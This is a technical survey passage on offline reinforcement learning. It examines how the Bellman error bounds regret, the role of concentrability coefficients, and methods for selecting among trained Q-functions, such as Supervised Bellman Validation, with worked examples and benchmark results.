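The regret of a greedy policy is a poor target for gradient descent because it changes only when the greedy action changes. If the estimate for A stays at 9.94 and the estimate for B rises from 9.93 to 9.95, regret jumps from 0 to 1 when B overtakes A and is constant before and after. Duan, Jin and Li (2021), in *Risk Bounds and Rademacher Complexity in Batch Reinforcement Learning*, compare this to classification, where the number of mistakes is equally hard to minimise and practitioners use a smoother surrogate loss. They treat the Bellman error as the surrogate for regret, which is justified only if a small Bellman error implies a small regret.

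*Q\* Approximation Schemes for Batch Reinforcement Learning* (Xie and Jiang, 2020) gives the cleanest version of that argument. Let $\epsilon = Q - \mathcal{T}^*Q$ be the Bellman error for optimal control, $\pi_Q$ the greedy policy for $Q$, and $\mu_\pi$ the occupancy measure of a policy $\pi$. Let $q(\pi)$ be the estimated value at the start, which is the average of $Q(s_0,a_0)$ when $\pi$ chooses the first action. The proof has four steps.

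1. Split the regret into three brackets by adding and subtracting estimated values:
$$J(\pi^*) - J(\pi_Q) = \big[J(\pi^*) - q(\pi^*)\big] + \big[q(\pi^*) - q(\pi_Q)\big] + \big[q(\pi_Q) - J(\pi_Q)\big].$$
2. Drop the middle bracket. It is never positive, because $\pi_Q$ takes the action with the highest estimate.
3. Rewrite the last bracket. It is the value error of $Q$ as an estimate for $\pi_Q$, and the previous section showed that a value error is the discounted sum of the Bellman errors along the policy's path. The sum equals $\mathbb{E}_{\mu_{\pi_Q}}[\epsilon]/(1-\gamma)$, since for the greedy policy $\mathcal{T}^{\pi_Q}Q$ and $\mathcal{T}^*Q$ are the same.
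4. Treat the first bracket in the same way, with the sign reversed. Since $\mathcal{T}^*$ assumes the best next action, $\mathcal{T}^{\pi^*}Q \le \mathcal{T}^*Q$, and the bracket is at most $-\mathbb{E}_{\mu_{\pi^*}}[\epsilon]/(1-\gamma)$.

Together these give

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\pi_Q) \;\le\; \frac{\mathbb{E}_{\mu_{\pi_Q}}[\epsilon] - \mathbb{E}_{\mu_{\pi^*}}[\epsilon]}{1-\gamma}.$$

For the estimate (60, 59.9), both averages are 5, so the bound is 0, which equals the true regret. For (9.94, 9.96), the error is 0.096 at every step under the greedy policy and −0.024 at every step under the optimal policy. The bound is $0.12/0.1 = 1.2$, close to the true regret of 1.

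This form of the bound isn't directly usable, because both averages run over paths that the data may not follow, and one of them belongs to the unknown optimal policy. To get a bound in terms of the data distribution $\nu$, replace the errors with their absolute values. Then let $C$ be the largest value of $\mu_\pi(s,a)/\nu(s,a)$ over all state-action pairs, for $\pi^*$ and $\pi_Q$. Neither policy can meet an average error more than $C$ times the average on the data, so

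$$J(\pi^*) - J(\pi_Q) \;\le\; \frac{2C}{1-\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_\nu|\epsilon|.$$

For algorithms that minimise a squared error, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives a similar bound with $\sqrt{C}$ in place of $C$ and the root mean squared Bellman error in place of the average. Duan and colleagues give a bound of the same form for tasks of $H$ steps, with $2H\sqrt{C}$ as the multiplier.

Taking absolute values loosens the bound. If the data contain A and B equally often, $C$ is 2, and the bound for the estimate (60, 59.9) rises from 0 to 200. Xie and Jiang therefore proposed an algorithm that keeps the signs. It minimises the largest weighted average of the Bellman errors, with candidate weights drawn from a second family of functions. Because the errors enter linearly, the double-sampling problem doesn't arise. However, combinations of the functions in the second family must be able to represent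 the ratio $\mu_\pi/\nu$ for every policy the algorithm might return.

### The horizon factor and the concentrability coefficient

The factor $1/(1-\gamma)$ is the effective horizon, roughly the number of steps over which rewards matter. It appears because the Bellman error is measured per step, while the return is a sum over steps. No proof can remove it in general, since in the one-state example a Bellman error below 0.1 leads to a regret of 1.

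A cruder proof would multiply by the horizon, $1/(1-\gamma)$, twice. It would combine the previous section's bound on the value error, which already contains this factor, with Singh and Yee's 1994 result that regret is at most $2/(1-\gamma)$ times the largest value error. At a discount factor of 0.99, this proof would bound regret by 20,000 times the largest Bellman error, while the direct proof bounds it by 200 times that error.

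The ratio $C$ is the concentrability coefficient. It is 1 if the state-action pairs in the data have the same distribution as the pairs the policies visit, and it grows as the pairs those policies visit become rarer in the data. If the optimal policy spends 10% of its discounted time on a pair that makes up 0.1% of the data, $C$ is at least 100. If the data are spread evenly over $N$ pairs, $C$ can't exceed $N$. If the data omit a pair that either policy visits, $C$ is infinite.

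When the coefficient is infinite, a bad policy can have zero Bellman error on the data. Suppose the data in the one-state example contain only action A, and take the estimate (19, 20). The backup of A is $1 + 0.9 \times 20 = 19$, so the Bellman error on the data is zero, but the greedy policy chooses B forever. The Bellman error of B is 1.1, but the data contain no transitions from which to measure it.

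Published guarantees differ in which policies the coefficient has to cover:

- The bound above needs only $\pi^*$ and $\pi_Q$. But nobody knows $\pi_Q$ before training, so Xie and Jiang take the maximum over every greedy policy that the family of Q-functions can produce.
- Duan and colleagues require the data at each step of the task to cover every state-action pair that any policy could reach at that step.
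- Many earlier analyses compare the data with the policy's state distribution at each separate time step, instead of with its occupancy measure.

The last definition can be needlessly pessimistic. Xie and Jiang describe a long chain of states with only one action, where the data follow the only possible policy exactly, so the occupancy-based coefficient is 1. At step $t$, however, the policy is in a single state with certainty, and that state makes up only $(1-\gamma)\gamma^t$ of the data. The ratio of these two probabilities is at least $1/(1-\gamma)$, so at a discount factor of 0.99 the coefficient is at least 100.

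The bound can be uninformative even when the coefficient $C$ is finite. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, regret can't exceed $1/(1-\gamma)$, so the bound adds information only if the average absolute Bellman error on the data is below $1/(2C)$. With $C = 25$, guaranteeing regret of at most 5% of that maximum requires an average error of at most 0.001. Engineers usually can't check whether the error is small enough, because computing $C$ requires the occupancy measure of the optimal policy.

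### Direct maximisation against residual minimisation

A bound of this kind leaves open how residual minimisation compares with simply maximising the return. Geist, Piot and Pietquin (2016), in *Is the Bellman residual a bad proxy?*, set up that comparison. Both of their methods search over the same policies, and only the objective differs. One method maximises the average return from a chosen distribution $\nu$ of starting states. The other minimises the residual

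$$\mathcal{J}_\nu(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{s\sim\nu}\Big[\max_a Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s)\Big],$$

which is the average gain from taking the best action once and then following $\pi$ again. In the one-state example, always choosing B has a residual of $9.1 - 9 = 0.1$, and always choosing A has a residual of 0.

Because $Q^\pi$ and $V^\pi$ are the true values of an actual policy, this residual is never negative. It needs no square or absolute value and so has no double-sampling bias. It also can't penalise an optimal policy for a badly scaled estimate such as (60, 59.9). The bound on regret improves too:

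$$\text{regret} \;\le\; \frac{C^*}{1-\gamma}\,\mathcal{J}_\nu(\pi),$$

where $C^*$ is the largest ratio between the optimal policy's state occupancy and $\nu$. The factor of 2 and the need to cover the learned policy disappear, because $V^\pi$ satisfies its own Bellman equation and the last bracket of the proof is zero. For always choosing B, the bound is $0.1/0.1 = 1$, exactly the regret.

For direct maximisation, Geist and colleagues knew of only one performance bound. It has the same coefficient $C^*$ but scales with the square of the horizon, and it requires that any mixture of two allowed policies is also allowed. They point out that the error terms in the two bounds measure different things, so the bounds are hard to compare, but nothing in the theory favoured direct maximisation.

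Geist and colleagues generated 100 random MDPs, each with 30 states and 4 actions. Each state-action pair led to one of 2 randomly chosen next states, with random probabilities. A tenth of the states gave a reward between 1 and 2, and the rest gave none. The discount factor was 0.99. The policies were softmax policies on random features. Both methods ran for 1,000 iterations with exact gradients computed from the known model, so there was no sampling noise.

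With starting states spread evenly, both methods improved the objective they were given. Minimising the residual also reduced the regret, but direct maximisation reduced it more. Direct maximisation often increased the residual substantially while the regret fell, and it could end with a low regret and a high residual. With the states weighted instead by the optimal policy's occupancy measure, which makes $C^*$ equal to 1, the two methods did about equally well.

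In the last experiment, the aim was now a high return from one starting state, and $\nu$ was a mixture of that state and the optimal policy's occupancy measure. Geist and colleagues raised the coefficient from 1 to 25 by changing the proportions. At 25, the mixture put 96% of its weight on the starting state and 4% on the occupancy measure. Direct maximisation did equally well at every coefficient. Residual minimisation matched it only at a coefficient of 1. As the coefficient grew, its regret rose until training brought no improvement over the initial policy. Yet it reached a lower residual than direct maximisation in every setting.

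A two-state example shows how this can happen. In the starting state the policy can wait or go, and neither gives a reward. Going leads permanently to a second state, where working gives a reward of 1 per step and idling gives none. The discount factor is 0.99. A policy that goes with probability one half and works half the time has a return of about 49, and its residual in the starting state is 0.49. If it works only a quarter of the time, its return halves, but so does its residual, because going has a smaller advantage over waiting. If $\nu$ puts all its weight on the starting state, minimising the residual therefore leads the policy to idle.

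Weight on the second state counteracts this, because the residual there falls as the policy works more. For this policy, the net effect favours working only if the second state has at least about half the weight, which corresponds to a coefficient of about 2 or less. The gradient that Geist and colleagues derive has the same two parts, one that raises the value of the states in $\nu$ and one that lowers the value of the states that the best actions lead to.

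The experiments have three limits. First, they provide little direct evidence about ordinary value-based methods, which search over arbitrary functions and don't know the true value of any policy. Lee and Yang also note that the residual in these experiments differs from the usual one. Value-based methods might be expected to do no better, since their bound has a worse coefficient, but Geist and colleagues didn't test them. Second, almost any softmax policy reaches most of the states in a small random MDP. Maximising the return directly may be less robust in a long corridor, where an untrained policy almost never finds the reward. Third, estimating the return directly requires new experience or importance sampling, so the recommendation is hard to follow with only a fixed dataset.

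The published NIPS reviews of *Is the Bellman residual a bad proxy?* (2017) were favourable, but one reviewer called the theory a modest extension and wanted the comparison repeated on standard benchmarks. Another asked whether a bound for direct maximisation could avoid the concentrability coefficient, since the experiments showed no dependence on it.

### Neural networks and value functions

In *An Experimental Comparison Between Temporal Difference and Residual Gradient*, Yin, Luo and colleagues (2022) ran a test closer to everyday practice. They trained neural Q-functions on fixed datasets from four environments with deterministic transitions, which remove the double-sampling problem. One method followed the full gradient of the squared Bellman error, and the other used the semi-gradient update used in DQN. The semi-gradient method earned more reward in all four environments.

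In a small grid world with a goal and several traps, residual minimisation learned a bad policy in 38 of 80 runs, while the semi-gradient method never did. In one pair of runs, the bad policy had a lower loss (about $10^{-9}$) than the good one (about $10^{-5}$).

The reward was 1 for reaching the goal and −0.01 for every other step, and the discount factor was 0.95, so wandering forever is worth $-0.01/0.05 = -0.2$. The network assigned the goal a value of −1.26, so reaching it appeared to be worth $1 - 0.95 \times 1.26 \approx -0.2$, the same as wandering. The goal is a terminal state, so its true value is zero, but Yin and colleagues deliberately left terminal values unconstrained. The dataset included every action in every other state, but none of those transitions determined the goal's value.

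This is the problem of missing transitions described in the previous section, and here it directly affects the policy. Fixing terminal values at zero would rule out this solution, so the failure rate of 38 in 80 doesn't apply to implementations that do so.

### What recent theory guarantees

Lee and Yang showed that gradient methods can minimise the squared Bellman error for control, even though the maximum makes it non-convex, if the Q-function has a separate entry for each state-action pair. The gradient is then the vector of Bellman errors multiplied by an invertible matrix, so it is zero only if every Bellman error is zero, which happens only at $Q^*$. With a smooth softmax in place of the maximum, ordinary gradient descent converges exponentially fast to the solution of the softened problem.

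With linear features, a further matrix projects the gradient onto fewer dimensions, so the gradient can be zero at points where the Bellman errors are not. There may be several such points, and Lee and Yang concede that relating the policies at these points to the optimal policy is generally difficult.

They do bound the loss of any greedy policy by $2\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ times the square root of the summed squared Bellman errors. This bound has no explicit concentrability coefficient, but the sum runs over all $N$ state-action pairs, so replacing it with an average introduces a factor of $\sqrt{N}$. The coefficient would contribute the same factor for evenly spread data. They also show that the minimiser is close to $Q^*$ if the features can represent $Q^*$ closely. In this second result, the multiplier on the representation error is about 2,180 for an MDP with 120 state-action pairs and a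 discount factor of 0.99, as in the random problems above.

These results assume known transition probabilities. For learning from data, Duan and colleagues prove that minimising the corrected empirical loss makes the true Bellman error small under almost no assumptions if each record contains two independent next states. With one next state per record, no algorithm can guarantee a small Bellman error in general unless the number of samples grows with the number of states. A guarantee without this growth is possible if the function family is complete, meaning that it contains the backup of each of its members.

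Kang and Jang improved the rate for the softmax version, trained by stochastic gradients with an auxiliary function. Given enough iterations, the gap between the mean squared Bellman error and its lowest value in the function family shrinks like $1/n$. Their proof requires a rich enough family of auxiliary functions and, for neural networks, sufficient width. In a test with 5 states and 3 actions, the measured exponents were between −1.01 and −0.97, close to the predicted −1.

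Kang and Jang say explicitly that they don't convert this into a guarantee for the policy, which would require assumptions about coverage. In the bound above, regret depends on the square root of the mean squared error, so a rate of $1/n$ for the error becomes $1/\sqrt{n}$ for regret. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, the discount factor is 0.99 and the concentrability coefficient is 100. A mean squared Bellman error of 0.0001 then guarantees only that regret is at most $2 \times 10 \times 100 \times 0.01 = 20$, when the largest possible return is 100.

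### Absolute or squared error

In *Rectifying Regression in Reinforcement Learning*, Ayoub, Szepesvári and colleagues (2025) argue that mean absolute prediction error is a better stand-in for regret than mean squared error. They study contextual bandits, one-step problems in which an algorithm observes a context, chooses an action and receives a reward. The same three-bracket split shows that regret is at most the sum of two mean absolute errors, one for the best policy's actions and one for the learned policy's. Each is at most the corresponding root mean squared error, so the bound using absolute error is tighter.

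Root mean squared error can be much larger than mean absolute error. A prediction that is off by 1 in one context out of 10,000 and exact elsewhere has a mean absolute error of 0.0001 but a root mean squared error of 0.01. Squaring gives rare contexts more influence on the error than they have on the return.

Training on the absolute loss can lead to a worse policy, because its minimiser is the median reward and good decisions depend on the mean. Suppose one action gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.4 and otherwise 0. Its mean reward is 0.4 but its median is 0, so a greedy policy would prefer an action that always gives 0.3. Ayoub and colleagues recommend the log-loss, the standard loss for predicting probabilities, which has the mean as its minimiser. When the best policy achieves almost the maximum reward, the regret bound for the log-loss shrinks like $1/n$. They construct such a problem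 in which minimising the squared loss, with probability at least 18%, selects a function whose mean absolute error is at least $1/(3\sqrt{n})$. There, a single unlucky reward in a rare context leads to the selection of a function that predicts worse in the common one.

The constants in the log-loss bound are large. Even in the most favourable case, with two actions and a modest family of functions, the bound falls below the largest possible regret only after about 1,900 samples.

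The only test of the idea beyond bandits used an inverted pendulum that a controller must keep upright. Fitted Q-iteration failed less often with the log-loss than with the squared loss when the features were coarse. With finer features the methods performed similarly, although learning was still fastest with the log-loss. A perfect policy exists in this environment, which is the favourable case in the theory. The mean absolute error is also still only an upper bound on regret. For example, the estimate (60, 59.9) has an absolute error of 50 but no regret.

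### When a separate network chooses the actions

All these bounds assume that the policy is greedy for the learned Q-function. In actor-critic methods, which are common in continuous control, one network (the critic) estimates the values of actions and another (the actor) learns to choose actions with high estimated values. If the actor doesn't find the action with the highest estimated value, the middle bracket of the proof can be positive, and even a perfect critic doesn't guarantee a good policy.

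In *A Loss Landscape Visualization Framework for Interpreting Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Guo and Gill (2026) trained four variants of an actor-critic algorithm to stabilise a simulated spacecraft starting 20 degrees from its target orientation. All four failed. In the two variants with a more robust critic loss and rescaled costs, the TD error fell steadily during training, yet the actor kept the torque close to its limit and the spacecraft never settled. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the shape of the actor's loss, which was steep in one direction and nearly flat in others, and so drove the policy towards the torque limit.

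The same two variants also divided all costs by 10, which makes TD errors ten times smaller without improving prediction. Their errors therefore can't be compared with those of the other two variants, although the scaling doesn't affect the fall in error within each run. Since no variant succeeded, the study can't show whether a working controller would have had a lower TD error.

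## Can the Bellman error pick the best of several trained policies?

The Bellman error can pick a good policy from several trained ones only if the data cover the right state-action pairs, at least one candidate nearly satisfies the Bellman equation, and the error estimate is free of double-sampling bias. These conditions often fail. Early attempts did not account for the double-sampling bias and got poor results.

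### The selection task

Engineers who train on a fixed dataset usually end up with many Q-functions, because they vary the network, the learning rate and the number of training steps. They must then choose one policy to deploy without testing any of the candidates. In supervised learning they would compare each model's predictions with held-out labels, but here the label would be the true value of an action, which the dataset doesn't contain. Liu, Nagarajan and colleagues (2026) point out in *When is Offline Policy Selection Sample Efficient for Reinforcement Learning?* that in most papers on offline reinforcement learning, researchers avoid the problem by running the candidates in the environment and reporting the best settings.

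Using the Bellman error to pick the best candidate is hard even when there are only two and one is exactly right. Jiang and Xie explain that an unbiased estimate of the error requires a second family of functions that can represent the candidates' Bellman backups, and someone has to choose that family too.

Three studies found that the squared TD error works badly for selecting policies, although it is easy to compute, taking one pass over the data. *Revisiting Bellman Errors for Offline Model Selection* (Zitovsky, de Marchi and colleagues, 2023) reports that Irpan and colleagues (2019) and Paine and colleagues (2020) found it a poor predictor of a value function's accuracy. Paine and colleagues did select good policies with fitted Q-evaluation. Tang and Wiens (2021), who studied model selection for healthcare, found that the candidate with the smallest TD error tended to be a poor choice.

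Zitovsky and colleagues replied that such results don't count against the Bellman error itself, because the squared TD error is a biased estimate of it. The bias is harmless during training with a frozen target, but it can distort comparisons between trained candidates, because each candidate's targets have their own variance.

Suppose two candidates for the machine both value selling correctly at 4, but the first values operating at 3.6 and the second at the correct 5. The first candidate sells the machine, for a regret of 1. Its target for operating is $3 + 0.8 \times 4 = 6.2$ if the machine keeps running and 3 if it stops, so its mean squared TD error is $(2.6^2 + 0.6^2)/2 = 3.56$. The second candidate has targets of 7 and 3 and a mean squared TD error of 4. Choosing the candidate with the lower error therefore selects the wrong one.

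This bias can't explain every negative result. Fujimoto and colleagues used deterministic simulators and policies, so their Bellman errors didn't have this bias, but they were still misleading. Zitovsky and colleagues suggest that past failures may also have occurred because the data had too little variety, or that every candidate's Bellman error may have been too high to be informative.

### Supervised Bellman Validation

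Their method, Supervised Bellman Validation (SBV), removes the bias by estimating each candidate's backup with a separate regression:

1. Split the recorded trajectories at random into a training set and a validation set, for example 80% and 20%.
2. Train all the candidates $Q_1, \dots, Q_M$ on the training set.
3. For each candidate, compute the target $r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q_m(s',a')$ at every training transition, and fit a new function $\hat B_m(s,a)$ to these targets by least squares. Least squares estimates the average target for each state and action, which is the backup.
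4. Tune this regression by its error in predicting the targets on the validation set.
5. Average $\big(Q_m(s,a) - \hat B_m(s,a)\big)^2$ over the validation set, and select the candidate with the lowest result.

For the machine, the regression averages the targets 6.2 and 3 to get 4.6, so the candidate with 3.6 scores $(3.6 - 4.6)^2 = 1$. The correct candidate's targets average 5, which equals its prediction, so it scores 0 and is selected.

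Step 4 is possible because freezing the candidate fixes the regression targets, so the regression has an ordinary validation error. That error should be no larger than the candidate's own squared TD error (here, 2.56 against 3.56). If it is larger, the regression needs a better model.

Farahmand and Szepesvári had earlier used separate data to train the candidates and to fit the regressions, which avoids bias from using the same transitions twice. On two Atari games, Zitovsky and colleagues found that the regressions predicted the backups better when fitted to the full training set already used for the candidates than when fitted to a separate set half the size.

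### The guarantee

Suppose every state-action pair makes up at least a fraction $\psi$ of the data. Let $\epsilon$ be the estimated root mean squared Bellman error of the selected candidate, and let $\delta$ bound the mistake in that estimate. Zitovsky and colleagues prove that

$$\text{value error} \le \frac{\epsilon+\delta}{\sqrt{\psi}\,(1-\gamma)}, \qquad \text{regret} \le \frac{2(\epsilon+\delta)}{\psi\,(1-\gamma)^2},$$

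where the value error is a root mean square over the data, measured against $Q^*$. The coverage condition is strict, because a single missing pair makes $\psi$ zero and both bounds infinite.

With 120 equally common pairs and a discount factor of 0.99, the bound on regret is 2.4 million times the Bellman error, while the bound on value error is only about 1,100 times. Zitovsky and colleagues infer from this difference that the Bellman error is more closely tied to accuracy than to policy quality, but the two bounds are weak evidence for this. Most of the difference comes from counting the horizon twice in the proof of the regret bound. The direct proof in the previous section gives a regret bound of about 2,200 times the Bellman error in the same case.

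### Results against fitted Q-evaluation

The main alternative is to estimate each policy's return and choose the policy with the highest estimate. Fitted Q-evaluation does this by learning a new Q-function for each candidate's policy and averaging its values over the starting states. The score depends only on the policy, so a candidate whose original Q-values are all 50 too high isn't penalised if it ranks the actions correctly. But fitted Q-evaluation is itself a reinforcement-learning algorithm, and there is no ordinary validation error for choosing its settings.

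Zitovsky and colleagues compared the methods on two small problems, scoring each method by the average value of the three policies it ranked highest, on a scale from 0 to 1. On the first problem, balancing a simulated bicycle, there was little randomness, and SBV scored 0.82 and the squared TD error 0.83. On the second, a simulated clinical trial with 30 patients and very noisy outcomes, SBV still did well but the squared TD error did much worse. Depending on its settings, fitted Q-evaluation scored 0.24 or 0.88 on the bicycle and 0 or 0.98 on the trial. In three of these four runs, its top-ranked policy was the one trained with the same algorithm and settings that it used itself.

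The larger test used recorded play from four Atari games, with three datasets per game and 10 million training transitions in each. The candidates were DQN networks saved at 50 points during training, in a standard shallow version and, except in Pong, a deeper one. The table gives the average return of each method's top five policies, scaled so that 0% is the worst possible five and 100% the best.

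| Method | Pong | Breakout | Asterix | Seaquest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SBV | 95% | 81% | 69% | 65% |
| Squared TD error | 87% | 64% | 60% | 47% |
| Importance sampling | 66% | 37% | 43% | 24% |
| Fitted Q-evaluation (one dataset per game) | 98% | 41% | 53% | 34% |
| SBV on those same datasets | 98% | 69% | 73% | 70% |

Zitovsky and colleagues ran fitted Q-evaluation with the same network as the shallow candidates, and it usually ranked these above the deep ones, although the best policies in Breakout, Asterix and Seaquest were deep. A larger network might have done better, so the comparison with SBV needs care. They tuned SBV's regression network on validation error, and they argue that fitted Q-evaluation offers no comparable way to tune.

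The candidates also suited SBV. The deep ones used an architecture that had already predicted backups well, and with early stopping they reached low Bellman errors, while the shallow ones had high Bellman errors throughout training. When the set contained only shallow candidates, SBV chose policies much worse than the best available.

A small simulated problem with 30 candidates, including $Q^*$, shows the same dependence. Zitovsky and colleagues called a Bellman error high if it exceeded the error of a function equal to zero everywhere. Among the candidates with high errors, the one with the lowest error had a return of 0.185, while the highest return was 0.953. When the low-error candidates were included, the candidates ranked top by Bellman error were all close to optimal.

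SBV takes a lot of compute on large problems. On one Atari dataset, it took about a week on six A100 GPUs, and fitted Q-evaluation took about two weeks. The squared TD error takes almost no time to compute, and Zitovsky and colleagues expect it to beat SBV in deterministic environments, where it has no bias and needs no regression. SBV also can't yet choose between actor-critic policies, because an actor can be bad even when its critic is accurate.

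### Stronger conditions than return estimation

Liu and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, picking the best policy is no easier than estimating a policy's return, even though it doesn't require knowing how good the best policy is. Suppose a policy's return lies between 0 and 100. We can add a new starting state with two actions, one that pays a fixed amount and ends the task, and one that starts the original task under that policy. A selection method that picks the better action also shows whether the return is above or below the fixed amount. If we set the fixed amount to 50 and then to the midpoint of the remaining range each time, seven comparisons locate the return to within 1.

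A reliable selection method therefore gives a reliable estimation method, so selection can't need much less data than estimation. For tasks with $A$ actions and $H$ steps, the number of episodes required can grow like $A^{H-1}$. Avoiding this growth requires extra assumptions, which depend on the method. Fitted Q-evaluation needs a suitable function family and data that cover every candidate policy. Selection by Bellman error needs a candidate whose Bellman error is small and data that cover an optimal policy as well as every candidate policy.

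Under those conditions, the selected policy falls short of the best candidate by at most

$$2H\sqrt{C\,(\varepsilon_{\text{sub}} + \varepsilon_{\text{est}})}.$$

Here $C$ is the concentrability coefficient, $\varepsilon_{\text{sub}}$ is the lowest mean squared Bellman error among the candidates, and $\varepsilon_{\text{est}}$ is the error from finite data. More data reduces only $\varepsilon_{\text{est}}$. If a task has 20 steps with rewards between 0 and 1, and $C = 4$ and $\varepsilon_{\text{sub}} = 0.01$, the guarantee allows a shortfall of up to 8 out of a possible 20 even with unlimited data.

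Liu and colleagues give an example with two candidates: $100\,Q^*$, which has an optimal greedy policy but a huge Bellman error, and $Q^*$ plus random noise. Choosing the lower Bellman error selects the noisy candidate, however much data is available. Adding $Q^*$ to the set would fix the problem, but an engineer who had $Q^*$ would have little need for a selection method. Engineers can at least estimate the lowest Bellman error in their set, whereas they can't estimate how well their data covers an optimal policy.

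### Selection methods since 2025

Liu and colleagues also propose Identifiable BE Selection (IBES), a less demanding variant of SBV. It uses regression to predict the candidate's TD error instead of its backup. If a candidate is nearly right, its expected TD error is close to zero everywhere, so a small network can represent that error. On the control tasks Acrobot and Cartpole, with and without added randomness, IBES needed less data than SBV to make good selections. With more data, the two methods performed equally well.

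The comparison with fitted Q-evaluation followed the theory fairly well. Fitted Q-evaluation had low regret when plenty of data covered the candidate policies. IBES did better when the data also included trajectories from a near-optimal policy, most clearly on Cartpole. Using fitted Q-evaluation to pick ten policies and IBES to choose one of them worked consistently well. Liu and colleagues suggest that fitted Q-evaluation is good at finding a strong shortlist but sometimes badly overestimates one policy on it.

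On Atari, neither method consistently beat a random choice. In Breakout, when the candidates came from early in training, IBES tended to pick the least trained ones because their values were still small, and so were their Bellman errors. For example, if a game gives 1 point every hundred steps, an untrained function that is zero everywhere has a mean squared Bellman error of only 0.01.

This result is compatible with the good Atari scores for SBV, even though both studies used Breakout and Seaquest. Liu and colleagues had 1 million transitions per dataset, half for training and half for selection, and their candidates came from a different algorithm, conservative Q-learning. They also judged a method by its single top choice, not by the average of five, and they didn't run SBV on Atari. Together, the studies suggest that selection by Bellman error works with a lot of data and well-chosen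 candidates, but can fail when there is less data or the candidates are less well chosen.

The Batch Value-Function Tournament (BVFT), which Jiang and Xie describe, avoids the separate regression model by comparing candidates two at a time. It puts state-action pairs in the same group if each candidate gives them nearly equal values, then averages the backups within each group. If one of the two candidates is correct, its values match its averaged backups up to rounding. The number of groups doesn't depend on the number of states. With more than two candidates, each is judged by its worst comparison. BVFT requires a complicated coverage condition, and its computation grows with the square of the number of candidates. In limited tests, Zitovsky and colleagues found BVFT comparable to SBV on Asterix but worse than chance on the clinical trial.

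*Model Selection for Off-policy Evaluation* (2025) replaces the groups with a linear model whose features come from the two candidates. If the features are the candidates' values, the test checks whether a candidate's TD errors average to zero when weighted by each set of values. This avoids double-sampling bias.

This tournament selects a Q-function for a fixed policy, so it can choose the settings of fitted Q-evaluation, which then ranks the policies. Zitovsky and colleagues had suggested using SBV in the same way. The tournament also requires less of the candidates, since one of them must be accurate for the policy being evaluated but none has to be close to $Q^*$. The benchmarks for this task have become much larger. *Model Selection for Off-Policy Evaluation via Bellman Tournaments* (2026) includes 220 cases with 60 versions of fitted Q-evaluation in each, and the squared TD error is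 still one of the baselines in its tests on the simulated robot Hopper.

### What a logged TD error measures

Engineers often look at the TD error in a training log before they try any of these methods. But the name covers two quantities, which Rojas and Lee (2026), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning and The Tale of Two Temporal Difference Errors*, call explicit and implicit. The explicit error is the target minus the prediction, which is the TD error used so far with the sign reversed. The implicit error is the change in the prediction after an update, divided by the step size $\alpha$:

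$$\delta^{\text{explicit}} = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q_t(s',a') - Q_t(s,a), \qquad \delta^{\text{implicit}} = \frac{Q_{t+1}(s,a) - Q_t(s,a)}{\alpha}.$$

If the Q-function is a table, the implicit and explicit errors are equal, because an update moves the entry by $\alpha$ times the explicit error. With linear features $x$ and one transition per update, the implicit error is $\|x\|^2$ times the explicit one. For the features $(1, 2)$, an explicit error of 2 gives an implicit error of 10. Batch updates add a further difference, because the update for each transition also changes the predictions for the others.

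Rojas and Lee measured a larger gap on an inverted pendulum for a network with two hidden layers than for a linear model. On Breakout, the gap was larger for a network with 6.7 million parameters than for one with 0.4 million. The gap shrank as training converged. They attribute the larger gaps to nonlinearity, but the pendulum comparison also introduced batches, and the two Breakout networks had the same number of layers, so the experiments don't isolate the cause.

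The difference between the explicit and implicit TD errors matters most for algorithms that reuse the TD error to estimate something else. In one that tracks the average reward per step, using the explicit error could make that estimate diverge on Breakout, and using the implicit error reduced the instability. For selecting a policy, only the explicit error estimates the Bellman error. The implicit error also depends on the features and the optimiser, so two networks with the same Bellman error can have different implicit errors.

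Even the explicit error can appear in a log as either an average or a mean square. At the correct value of 5 for operating the machine, the two possible TD errors are 2 and −2, so the logged average is 0 and the logged mean squared loss is 4.

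## When approximate updates are repeated, which error do the guarantees track?

For value iteration, the guarantees track the error in each round, which is the difference between the new Q-function and the exact backup of the previous one. In fixed-target regression, the expected training loss equals the mean square of this error plus a constant that doesn't depend on the fit. Bas-Serrano and colleagues complain that such algorithms minimise only a proxy for the tracked error, which is true of Bellman residual minimisation but not of fixed-target regression.

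### How the errors of successive rounds add up

Value iteration applies the operator $\mathcal{T}^*$ repeatedly and converges to $Q^*$ when the backups are exact. Approximate value iteration introduces an error $e_j$ in each backup, so $Q_j = \mathcal{T}^*Q_{j-1} + e_j$. An error-propagation theorem bounds the regret of the final policy in terms of these errors.

The classical theorem uses the largest error. Let $\|\cdot\|$ be the largest absolute value over all state-action pairs, and suppose $\|e_j\| \le \varepsilon$ in every round.

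1. Since $Q^* = \mathcal{T}^*Q^*$, the value error after round $j$ is $e_j + (\mathcal{T}^*Q_{j-1} - \mathcal{T}^*Q^*)$. The operator shrinks differences by the factor $\gamma$, so $\|Q_j - Q^*\| \le \|e_j\| + \gamma\|Q_{j-1} - Q^*\|$.
2. Applying this inequality to every round up to the last one, $J$, gives
$$\|Q_J - Q^*\| \;\le\; \sum_{j=1}^{J}\gamma^{J-j}\|e_j\| + \gamma^J\|Q_0 - Q^*\|.$$
The second term vanishes as $J$ grows, and the sum is at most $\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$.
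3. If every value error is at most $D$, the greedy action is at most $2D$ worse than the best action, because each of the two estimates can be off by $D$. The policy can make such a mistake at every step, so its regret $L$ satisfies $L \le 2D + \gamma L$, which means $L \le 2D/(1-\gamma)$.
4. The usual statement fixes the first action and counts only the policy's later mistakes, which adds a factor of $\gamma$. With $D = \varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$, the limit for many rounds is
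$$\|Q^* - Q^{\pi_J}\| \;\le\; \frac{2\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\varepsilon.$$

The table shows how demanding this is when rewards lie between 0 and 1. Its last column gives the per-round error that guarantees a shortfall of at most 5% of the largest possible return.

| Discount factor | Multiplier | Largest possible return | Error allowed per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 40 | 5 | 0.006 |
| 0.9 | 180 | 10 | 0.003 |
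| 0.99 | 19,800 | 100 | 0.00025 |

The horizon $1/(1-\gamma)$ appears twice here, but only once in the single-step bound on regret from the Bellman error. If the updates settle, so that $Q_J$ and $Q_{J-1}$ nearly coincide, then $e_J$ is nearly the Bellman error of $Q_J$ and the single-step bound applies. The second factor covers errors that change from round to round and so keep the Q-function from settling.

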